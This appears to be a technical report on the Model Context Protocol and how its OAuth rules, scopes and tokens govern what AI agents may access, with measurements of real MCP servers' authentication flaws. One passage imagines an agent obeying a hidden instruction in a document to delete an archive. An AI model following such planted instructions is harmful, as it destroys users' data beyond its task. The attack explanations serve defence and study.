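# Agent protocols written by AI developers, such as the Model Context Protocol, as working standards for what agents may do

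## What agent protocols do and how widely MCP is used

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, such as searching a mailbox, changing a file or querying a company's database. For each of these actions, it needs a connection to the program that holds the data. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for such connections. It specifies the format of the messages, which side sends what, and how the other side must respond. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Other protocols include Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, and several that let agents make payments.

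Without a common protocol, every AI application needs its own connector to every service. According to its specification, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which lets developers write support for a programming language once and use it in many code editors. Similarly, a company can write one MCP connector for a service such as its calendar, and every application that supports MCP can use it.

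An agent that sends an email or deletes a record through such a connector acts on behalf of a person or organisation. Giving it the authority to do so is delegation. The protocol shapes how people delegate, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request, from the user to the server and back

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the AI application that a user opens is called the host. It runs the model and forwards the model's requests to other programs. These programs, called MCP servers, offer tools or data to agents and can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. For each service the user has connected, the host creates an MCP client, a component that communicates with only one server. In an example from the MCP documentation, the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for a remote server that belongs to Sentry, an error-tracking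 service, and another for a local server that reads the user's files.

The model cannot use a tool without a description of it, so the client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server replies with a list of one tool, `get_weather`, with a one-line English description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts (here a city name or zip code). The host merges the lists from all its servers and passes the combined list to the model.

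The model then matches the user's question to `get_weather` and fills in "New York". This is a tool call, a request to run one named function on a server. The model does not communicate with the server directly, so the host intercepts the call and the client sends it on as a `tools/call` message, a few lines of structured text with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns the result, which in this example is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

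If a server needs more input from the user before it can finish, it can return a question instead of a result. The host shows the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. MCP's term for this is elicitation. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its July 2026 release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said elicitation would let the company's tools check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data.

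The path used to fetch a weather report can also carry actions with consequences, such as sending an email. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host control over such actions. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. It also keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the information it needs. A host can add an approval step, which holds a call until a person allows or denies it. This step happens entirely inside the host. The `tools/call` message has no field for approval, so the server receives the same message whether or not a person read the request.

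### OAuth: consent screens, access tokens and scopes

An agent can look up the weather without anyone's permission, but before it reads a mailbox, the server needs some evidence that the owner has allowed it. For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, a set of internet standards that websites have long used to let one program access a person's account with another. Anyone who has allowed a new app to read their online calendar has probably used OAuth. The app gets limited access and never holds the user's password. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't hold the password either.

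Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets permission to use a server. The client first sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and indicates where to find its authorization server, the program that interacts with the user and issues credentials. The client opens that address in the user's browser, where the user typically logs in and sees a consent screen naming the application and the access it is requesting. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends a short code back through the browser. The client exchanges this code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request to show that it has permission.

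A token can limit an agent to part of an account. It carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If an agent with only that scope tries to change a file, the server can reject the request and name the missing scope, such as `files:write`. The client can then send the user back to the authorization server to approve that scope, a process the specification calls step-up authorization.

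The consent screen appears when the user connects an account, and the resulting token covers every later call within its scopes. The host's approval step applies to only one call. If a user grants `files:write` on Monday, the user may not be asked before the agent overwrites a file on Friday, unless the host adds an approval step.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Under the specification, local servers that communicate over standard input and output, which programs on the same machine use to pass text to each other, should not follow the OAuth procedure and should instead take their credentials from the machine's settings. The specification does not cover how the authorization server works internally, so the server's operator decides what the consent screen shows.

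### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY commit a developer to

A few capitalized words, such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY, determine how much a specification leaves open. MCP takes their meaning from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its document *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MAY as truly optional. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first.

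In practice, a SHOULD leaves the decision to the implementer, the developer who builds the host, client or server. Software that breaks a MUST does not conform to the specification, but a developer can set aside a SHOULD for a considered reason and still conform. Bradner's definition does not require the developer to publish that reason or get anyone else to agree with it.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, but the protocol mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools. A host that runs some calls without asking anyone can therefore still conform. Servers, by contrast, MUST validate all the inputs they receive. What the other side can check can't fully explain this difference, because a client cannot see a server validate its inputs any more than a server can see whether a host displayed a dialog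 box. Bradner reserved MUST for rules that programs need in order to work together or that limit harmful behaviour, and a rule about approving deletions could plausibly qualify on the second ground.

On the front page of the Model Context Protocol specification, key words such as "must" and "should" have their special force only when they appear in capitals. The page states that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case. The page also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementers SHOULD build consent into their applications. By the specification's own conventions, the sentence on consent is therefore a principle backed by a recommendation, though a casual reader could take it for a binding rule.

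### Five releases in under two years

These rules have changed several times. MCP versions have dates for names, and as the Model Context Protocol documentation explains, the date marks the last change that broke compatibility with older software. There have been five releases:

- **2024-11-05.** The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had the arrangement of host, client and server. Anthropic made it public on 25 November 2024.
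- **2025-03-26.** This version still allowed programs to bundle several messages into one batch, a feature that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project removed in the next.
- **2025-06-18.** Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) lists OAuth-based authorization and elicitation among the main concerns of this release.
- **2025-11-25.** The Model Context Protocol project published this version on MCP's first anniversary, with experimental support for long-running work.
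- **2026-07-28.** This is the current version and the largest revision since the launch.

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server opened a session with a handshake and then both kept track of the session. Now each request is independent and carries its own version number and list of capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes it much easier to run a server for large numbers of users. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap the project updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

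Clients and servers may support several versions at once, so a new release doesn't immediately replace the old one. A feature maintainers mark for removal normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months after that. A rule introduced in the July 2026 version applies only to software whose developers have adopted that version.

### How many people use it

MCP's maintainers most often cite downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries that developers build into their programs so that the programs can use MCP. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs, and the TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a rounder figure of more than 400 million a month, four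 times the level at the start of the year. By late November the total had passed 5 billion, according to the project's anniversary post in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). More than 4.5 billion of those downloads came in the preceding twelve months, an average of at least 375 million a month.

Growth on that scale is real, but a download only means that a copy of a library was fetched from a package registry. Automated systems that test and deploy software often fetch a new copy each time they run, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy may account for very few. The count doesn't distinguish widely used products from abandoned experiments, and it doesn't include tool calls. It also doesn't show how developers use the library, such as whether their servers require an access token or whether their hosts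 prompt the user before deleting anything.

Some other figures measure actual use more directly. In July 2026 Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers, which Anthropic said millions of people used every day. The directory had just over 75 entries in December 2025, when Anthropic published *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, said in the MCP project's July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries his company receives each month. There is less independent evidence. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) gathered accounts from 46 software professionals and found MCP both at young startups and in regulated industries such as aerospace. These accounts help show the range of users, but 46 people are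 too few to establish how common MCP is.

The companies that support MCP are perhaps better evidence of its wide use than any count. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all support it in their cloud services, and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, employs one of its maintainers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. A de facto standard is a specification that most of an industry follows although no law or formal standards body requires it.

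### How a message format becomes a standard for delegation

Users and organisations grant authority to agents, and MCP only sets the form in which they can do so, including what an agent can ask for. Agents make requests through named tools and scopes, and a user can choose only among those on offer. If a server has a single scope for both reading and writing, its users cannot grant reading alone, however carefully the host is designed.

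The protocol also determines who is asked for permission. For access to an account, it is the user, in a browser. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while more and more agents run in the cloud for users who are not present. Because the standard does not cover this case well, developers improvise. Existing servers use API keys (fixed passwords for programs) that someone has pasted in, and long-lived tokens. These credentials may remain valid after the task is finished.

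Under the Model Context Protocol specification, if a server refuses a client's first request without indicating which scopes the client needs, the client SHOULD request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. The client can therefore request all those permissions without anyone having decided that the agent needs them all for its task.

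Download figures are flawed, but they matter here because of defaults like these. A developer who installs an SDK and changes nothing gets the behaviour its maintainers chose. Much is still left to the host, since MCP does not dictate how applications use their models, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

### The command-line objection

Some developers doubt that agents need a protocol at all. An agent that can type commands into a terminal can already use thousands of programs, which have their own help pages and ways of logging in. An agent that operates a browser can use a website much as a person does. Neither approach requires anyone to write a server first. An MCP host that loads the full list of tools also fills part of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, with descriptions of tools it may never use. The maintainers accept this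 last point, and their Model Context Protocol roadmap includes work on "progressive discovery", by which a client would learn about tools as it needs them.

Four maintainers, from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the broader objection in New York in April 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026). They thought direct command-line access would often be too open-ended in companies and on the web, though they did not dispute that command-line tools suit a developer who works on their own machine and watches what the agent does. Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services called MCP a "control point" where a company can recognise that the caller is an agent and restrict what it does. Nick Cooper of OpenAI did not expect any single protocol to cover every case.

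All four work for companies that have invested in MCP, but their argument has a technical basis. Since July 2026, a request to a remote server must name the tool in its header, the part of a web message that intermediaries read first. A company can therefore route its agents' traffic through a gateway that allows `search` and blocks `delete_record` without reading the rest of the message. Terminal commands and clicks on a web page have no such standard label, so security software has to work out from their content what the agent is doing.

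The advantage is smaller on a single machine, because a local MCP server gets its credentials from the same environment as any command-line program. The reply also doesn't cover an agent that has both MCP and a terminal. If both can reach the customer database, the agent can delete a record through either one, but MCP's rules apply only when it uses the MCP server. A company that wants to control the agent through MCP has to close off the terminal separately.

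## How MCP's authorization rules decide what an agent may access

For remote MCP servers that use OAuth, the July 2026 specification has rules for how a client chooses its first scopes, how it gets more, and where its access token is valid. The server's developer decides what each scope means.

### From `files:read` to `files:write`

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant to summarise the latest budget on the company's file server. The assistant has never used this server, so its MCP client sends a request without a token. The server returns the status code 401, meaning the request needs authorization. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example, this response includes the scope `files:read` and the address of a metadata document that lists the authorization servers the file server accepts tokens from.

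The client picks an authorization server from the document and must identify itself to that server. An assistant and a file server often have no earlier relationship, and the specification's preferred method doesn't require one. The client gives a web address that its developer controls, and the authorization server reads the client's name and other details from that page. The client then requests `files:read`. After the user consents, the client receives a code and exchanges it for an access token.

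Two checks protect this exchange. The client sends a scrambled form of a new secret with its first request and reveals the secret only when it redeems the code, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it. The second check is stricter in the July 2026 version. If the authorization server includes its identifier in the response, the client must confirm that this is the server it sent the user to. Otherwise, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one.

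The assistant can now read the budget. When the user asks it to correct a figure, the server returns status code 403 because the token is valid but doesn't cover the edit. The response lists `files:write` as the required scope. The client sends the user back to the authorization server, requests `files:read` and `files:write` together, and retries the edit with the new token.

Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the authorization server decides what consent the new request needs. Some clients may not give the user a way to consent. In a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user described an error message with no way to approve the missing scope during the session. The user apparently had to log out and go through the whole consent process again.

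### How a client chooses its first scopes

A general-purpose client can't interpret an unfamiliar server's scopes, so the specification sets an order for choosing which ones to request. If the 401 response lists scopes, the client SHOULD request those. If it lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. If there is no published list either, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorization server determines what to grant.

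In the budget example, the client requests only `files:read` because the 401 response includes that scope. Servers SHOULD include a scope in that response, but they don't have to. If the developer omits it and publishes a list of scopes containing `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:delete`, a client that follows the rules requests all three, even though it only needs to summarise one document.

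Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends the fallback of requesting every scope a server lists, arguing that the authorization server and the user can decide on the right permissions when the user is asked for consent. The same page describes an attack that this fallback makes worse. If a server lists every scope it has and the client requests them all, an attacker who finds the token in a log gains access to files, databases and administrative functions at once. The page also warns that users decline consent screens that list too many scopes.

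The defence is strongest when the consent screen lets users choose which scopes to grant. An authorization server may issue a token with fewer scopes than the client requested, but MCP doesn't require it to let users choose. If the screen has only one button to approve every scope, a user who wants the summary must also grant permission to delete.

A short `scopes_supported` list avoids this problem but gives readers less information about the server. A 401 or 403 response can include scopes that aren't on the list, so a security team that reads it before approving a server can't rely on it to show all the access an agent could eventually obtain.

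### Why permissions accumulate

In the example, the client requests `files:read` again, even though the user has already granted it, because the new token replaces the old one. If the client requested only `files:write`, the new token might not let it read files.

Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an authorization loop that an engineer ran into at WunderGraph, a company whose software turns business data into MCP tools. On a test server, `get_employees` needed the scope `employees:read` and `update_employee_mood` needed `employees:write`. The client was the example program from MCP's official TypeScript SDK. The agent could read records at first, but when it tried to update one, the server's response listed `employees:write` and the client requested only that scope. The new token could write but not read, so the next read failed. The client then requested `employees:read`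 and lost `employees:write`, and the browser kept opening for authorization.

Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), servers were supposed to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each 403 response. Soormally objected that servers would then have to track every client's scopes, and that their responses would no longer describe what the operation needed. The proposed remedy was for servers to name only the scopes for the current operation and for clients to keep the running total. The July 2026 specification works this way. Descope, which sells login software, lists the change as SEP-2350. A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is a document that proposes a change to MCP.

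A client now combines the scopes it has already requested with those in the latest 403 response. This ends the loop, but the set of scopes never shrinks. Suppose the assistant reads the budget at nine, corrects it at ten and requests `files:delete` at eleven to remove a duplicate. At three it opens a document containing a hidden instruction to delete the archive. If the assistant follows that instruction, its token still permits the deletion, even though the only task that needed `files:delete` was four hours earlier.

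The specification has no step in which a client gives up a scope it has finished using. A developer can add one, for example by starting the next task with a new, narrower request. But whenever the agent needs the dropped scope again, the user has to go back to the browser to authorize it, which is a nuisance and may stop an agent that works unattended.

The wording is also not entirely clear about whether a client should request permissions again after a user has refused them. Under the rules on choosing scopes, the client adds new scopes to those it was previously *granted*, but under the step-up procedure it adds them to those it previously *requested*. If a user allowed two of three requested scopes, a client that follows the step-up procedure exactly will request the third again the next time it needs additional scopes.

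Step-up authorization doesn't establish that the user is still present. As WorkOS points out, it covers what a token may do, while a different internet standard covers how recently and how reliably a person proved their presence. MCP doesn't include that standard. Dissanayaka calls step-up "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller" and leaves it to the software around the agent to check whether the user would still want a particular call.

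### Refresh tokens and access that outlasts the conversation

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working. If a token expires halfway through a task, the agent would have to send the user back to the browser, unless it also holds a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token without involving the user.

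Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request the `offline_access` scope. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, observed that major clients such as Claude, Cursor and VS Code weren't requesting it because they couldn't tell whether an authorization server expected them to. The July 2026 specification adopted Dawson's proposal, so a client that wants a refresh token MAY now request `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it, but MUST NOT assume it will receive the token. An MCP server SHOULD NOT ask for this scope, since reading a file never in itself requires long-lived access.

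The client's developer therefore decides whether to request lasting access, and the authorization server's operator decides whether to grant it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents refresh tokens and step-up together as the way agents can keep working long after the user's first interaction. The combination also increases the risk from accumulated scopes. If the assistant in the example has a refresh token, it can still use `files:delete` the next day, when the user has forgotten the duplicate file.

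The specification sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens or refresh tokens. For applications that can't keep a secret of their own, such as most programs on a user's computer, the authorization server MUST replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. This prevents a thief and the real client from both using the same refresh token for long, but it doesn't shorten the access of an agent using its own token.

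### One token for one server

A client MUST name the MCP server it will use when it sends the user to the consent screen and again when it requests the token. The authorization server can then record that name in the token as its audience, the server for which the token is valid. An MCP server MUST reject any token issued for a different server.

This matters when several servers trust the same login system. Suppose the user has also connected the assistant to a weather server run by a dishonest operator. The operator could take the token the assistant sends with each request and present it to the file server. If the file server checked only that the company's login system had issued the token, it might accept the request. Dissanayaka considers this the most common exploit in production systems but gives no count.

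The protection is complete only if the authorization server supports audiences, which identify the server a token is meant for. Some authorization servers don't. Clients must still send them the MCP server's name, but the MCP server then has to find another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another service. If the file server needs to fetch a document from a separate storage service, it must use a different token issued by the storage service's authorization server. Forwarding the client's token would make it hard to tell from the logs who had requested what, and anyone with a stolen token could use the file server to reach the storage service.

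The ban stops one credential from opening a whole chain of services, but the scopes the user approved apply only at the first one. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains that MCP doesn't specify how a server proves its identity to the services behind it. The file server might hold an administrator's key to all of the company's storage. `files:read` then limits the agent only because the file server's code checks the scope before using the key, and a bug in that code could expose everything the key can open.

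An MCP server that connects clients to another company's service creates a further risk, called the confused deputy problem. The server may use a single identity with the outside service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may store a cookie in the browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the attacker receives an authorization code for the user's account without the user being asked for consent. MCP leaves the contents of most consent screens to their operators, but to prevent this attack it requires the MCP server to show its own consent page for each client, with the client's name, the outside scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result.

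### What the rules leave open

These rules apply only if a server uses MCP's optional authorization, and many remote servers don't, as the next section shows. The OAuth rules don't cover local servers that communicate over standard input and output. Those servers run with the same privileges as the program that starts them, unless a developer adds a sandbox. If a client offers one-click installation of a local server, the security guide requires it to show the user the exact command before running it. A user who approves the command allows the program to run and to access anything its privileges permit.

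Developers define their own scopes, even on a remote server that follows every rule. In Soormally's design, an agent needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to see the tools, and both `mcp:tools:call` and a tool-specific scope to use one. Another developer can put everything under `full-access`. The security guide lists this as a common mistake, but the specification doesn't prohibit it.

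Without a shared vocabulary, servers can also use the same scope name to mean different things. For example, `files:write` might include deletion on one server but not on another. A company that wants to stop its agents from deleting anything can't do this with one rule about scopes, and has to examine each server. Servers MUST recognise that a broad scope can include narrower ones, but each developer decides which scopes include which. A developer can also change what a scope covers after users have granted it. The guide discourages this only when it is done silently, without a new version.

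### How the rules changed from March 2025 to July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) first included OAuth rules in its March 2025 version. In that version's example, the MCP server was its own authorization server, so the developer of a small tool might also have to run a login system. The version had no procedure for choosing scopes and did not require that a token be valid for only one server.

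In June 2025 the maintainers moved the job of issuing tokens and handling logins from MCP servers to a dedicated authorization server, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist. This made it easier for companies to use the login systems they already had. According to the protocol's list of changes, the same version required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

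MCP's authorization rules did not cover scopes in detail until November 2025, when they added the order for choosing scopes and the step-up procedure. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) describes this addition as "incremental scope consent". The same version also introduced a way for clients to identify themselves with a web address. An older method, in which each client registers automatically with each authorization server, was recommended in March 2025, became optional in November, and was deprecated in July 2026.

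The July 2026 version added the check on the authorization server's identity and tied each client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. It also added the union rule and the guidance on refresh tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the first two changes but omits the other two, so a developer who updates a client from that list alone could miss the rule that prevents Soormally's loop. Tabata stresses that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. The same release made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension. This extension lets an employer consent in place of the user.

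These revisions set much stricter rules for who can use a token than for how much it allows. They require (MUST) the audience check, protection of the authorization code and the check on the authorization server's identity, but only recommend (SHOULD) the order in which clients choose scopes, the naming of scopes in a 401 response and short token lifetimes. This difference is partly unavoidable because a program can compare two identifiers exactly, but no universal test can determine whether `files:write` allows more than a task needs.

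### Whether a smallest permission exists

Under the specification, clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need for what they intend to do. This advice is easiest to follow if each task has a single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) tested whether such a set always exists in the permission catalogues that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. Google's covers 23,852 operations in 517 programming interfaces. Microsoft's covers Graph, the interface to services such as Teams, and links 919 permissions to the operations they allow.

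Xu treats a task as a set of operations and a grant as a set of scopes. A grant is sufficient if its scopes allow every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another only if the second allows every operation the first does and at least one more. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can have two minimal grants that each allow an operation the other doesn't, in which case neither is smaller.

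No public record shows what deployed agents do all day, so Xu generated tasks from the catalogues themselves. A typical Google task consists of all the operations on one kind of resource. A Graph task consists of operations whose addresses begin the same way. The results differ sharply between the two companies:

| Catalogue | Tasks | Tasks with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
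| Microsoft Graph, as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

One of the Google cases is reading information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. The scopes `bigquery` and `cloud-platform.read-only` are each sufficient for this. `bigquery` allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something. `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 operations across many more services, but by Xu's count only 61 of them change anything. `bigquery` would therefore be preferable for limiting leaks, and `cloud-platform.read-only` for limiting damage.

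Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent can hold one minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings seldom help in choosing between competing grants. In the two Graph modes with enough data, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs have the same rating. The scale is coarse in general, as about 61% of pairs in which one grant is plainly larger also have equal ratings.

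Xu then had six frontier models make 1,708 choices among sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to pick the one that gave the least extra authority. They picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of the choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A benchmark that checked only whether the grant was minimal would give these models nearly perfect scores.

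In a separate test in which every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each permission allowed. An MCP client that receives `files:write` in a 403 response gets the permission's name but not the number of operations it allows.

The study's results for step-up authorization are more reassuring. Xu built 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight Google operations and chose the narrowest available scope at each step. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, this produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow, so requesting scopes step by step rarely leads to broader access than requesting them all at the start. The comparison doesn't account for how long an agent keeps its access, so an agent that keeps `files:delete` for four hours after its last deletion still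 counts as holding the minimum. Xu had no equivalent data for Graph, where competing grants are far more common.

These percentages come from generated tasks, and a real workload could produce higher or lower ones. They also describe the catalogues of two large companies, whereas MCP servers can define simpler scopes of their own. But a developer who builds an MCP server on top of Graph has to obtain Graph permissions for it, and so faces the same choice, which MCP's rules don't cover.

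The advice to request as little as possible still helps, but it doesn't always determine which grant to request. It rules out any grant that is larger than another sufficient one, which leaves a single choice for about 97% of the Google tasks and 70% of the Graph tasks. For the rest, someone has to decide which risk matters more. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, but a 403 response in MCP can only list scopes that are all required and can't offer a choice between them. The server's developer therefore makes that decision before the user sees a consent screen.

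Owners of permission catalogues could remove many of these dilemmas by adding intermediate permissions. Xu attributes between 41.3% and 66.9% of the competing pairs to differences in granularity, typically between a coarse permission that covers a small area and a fine one that covers a large area. A permission that covers only what the two have in common would be smaller than both. Microsoft and Google would have to add such permissions to catalogues that many applications already use, while the developer of a new MCP server can define them from the start.

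## How remote MCP servers check who is calling

A remote MCP server has a web address, so any program that can reach the address can send the server a tool call. MCP authorization is optional, so an operator who doesn't want to use OAuth can require a fixed key instead or answer every caller. Several studies published in 2026 measured what operators and developers do in practice.

### What 7,973 live servers required

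Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count of live servers, from May 2026, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP, such as `tools/list`, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied in the right format. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

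| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An open server isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of the open servers in a random sample the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so we can't estimate from it how common such serious exposures are.

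The figure of 40.55% may also be a poor guide to the servers people use most. FOFA and Shodan can miss servers on private networks or behind content delivery networks, companies that receive web traffic on a site's behalf, and they could be missing many. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 servers from two public directories and could reach 76. Of these, 65 were on the network of one such company, Cloudflare, although the sample leaned heavily on a single hosting platform. Zhou and colleagues also give an abandoned demonstration the same weight as a server with a million users.

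### Static keys compared with OAuth

A static key is a fixed string that the operator creates and the user pastes into the host's settings. The client sends it with every request, much as it would an OAuth access token. The operator needs no authorization server or consent screen, and the user doesn't need to open a browser. This can be enough when a developer is the server's only user, and Zhou and colleagues note that static keys are common in such cases.

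Static keys have drawbacks when several people or applications use the same server. With OAuth, each user consents separately and gets a token that can carry scopes and an expiry date. A static key has none of these features unless the developer builds them. If five colleagues share a key, the server can't tell whose agent deleted a file, and the operator can't revoke one person's access without replacing the key for all five. The key shows that the caller has a copy of it, but doesn't record that anyone consented to the access.

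*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported vulnerabilities in servers whose static tokens were often predictable or empty. A server with such a token is little better protected than an open one.

### Flaws in every OAuth server tested

OAuth gives better protection than a static key only if the developer implements its checks. Zhou and colleagues looked for missing checks in servers that use automatic client registration, the older method that MCP deprecated in July 2026. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this method. The researchers could test 119 of these. They excluded the rest, which included duplicates, servers that failed to connect and servers behind company access controls.

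All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker who tricked a user into approving that client could receive the user's authorization code. On 81, a client could omit or weaken the one-time secret that protects the code. On 72, the consent page didn't show the address that would receive the code, so users had little chance of noticing a problem. The researchers concluded that many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account, and nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

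The researchers tested only OAuth servers with automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, so these results don't extend to all OAuth servers. They also stopped before taking over any real accounts. OAuth security is also poor outside MCP. An earlier study they cite found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what a connection needs to work, while the rules were changing quickly. This is plausible, because an honest user can log in normally even when a security check is missing, so a developer who tests the server only by logging in will not notice the omission.

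### Why a later assessment found more servers without OAuth

In August 2026 Padilla reported that 380 of 414 MCP servers audited, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The server addresses came from eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories and public records of website certificates. Four scans in July confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla ran the full set of security tests on 414 of them.

The 91.8% should be compared with the 69.55% of servers in the May study that lacked OAuth, which includes those with static keys. Comparing it with the 40.55% from May would exaggerate the difference, because that figure covers only servers that required nothing at all. Padilla counted servers that required no credential separately in only one scan, on 21 July, and found 106 among 464, or about 23%. Padilla therefore overstates the result by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the paper's discussion.

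The way Padilla selected servers explains much of the remaining gap. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it replied normally to an opening message sent without credentials, and didn't test servers that returned an authentication error. Servers that follow MCP's OAuth procedure are supposed to return such an error to a client without a token, so this method excluded many OAuth servers before the count began. Zhou and colleagues recorded which credentials servers required, so they could include OAuth servers, though they may have excluded some by requiring a reply in MCP format. Because the samples differ so much, the two studies can't show whether OAuth use rose or fell between May and July.

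Both studies suggest that many public servers are experiments. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. The most dangerous servers lasted longer. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical were gone. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools for running commands on the server's own machine without a credential. The count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may not work as described.

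### What hosting platforms do by default

Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts an OAuth gateway in front of all of them, so their developers don't have to build a login. When Sohail contacted 56 servers hosted there, 53 required authentication, three failed to connect properly and none were open. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication, three failed and seven let anyone list their tools.

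Padilla describes the opposite default at Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, general hosting platforms that give a new server a public address and don't require authentication. The same server deployed on one of these platforms accepts calls from anyone unless its code includes its own check.

Sohail's sample is small and dates from June 2025, and developers who choose Smithery may be more careful to begin with, as Sohail acknowledges. The paper also wrongly states that MCP requires OAuth for hosted servers. The specification already made authorization optional in March 2025, and the July 2026 version still does, so Smithery's gateway is stricter than the protocol.

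### When a server authorizes once and serves any caller

A server can obtain a user's permission properly and still fail to check who is calling it afterwards. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. One of their examples is an MCP server for Slack, the workplace messaging service, that logs in with a powerful token when it starts and then uses that token for every tool call.

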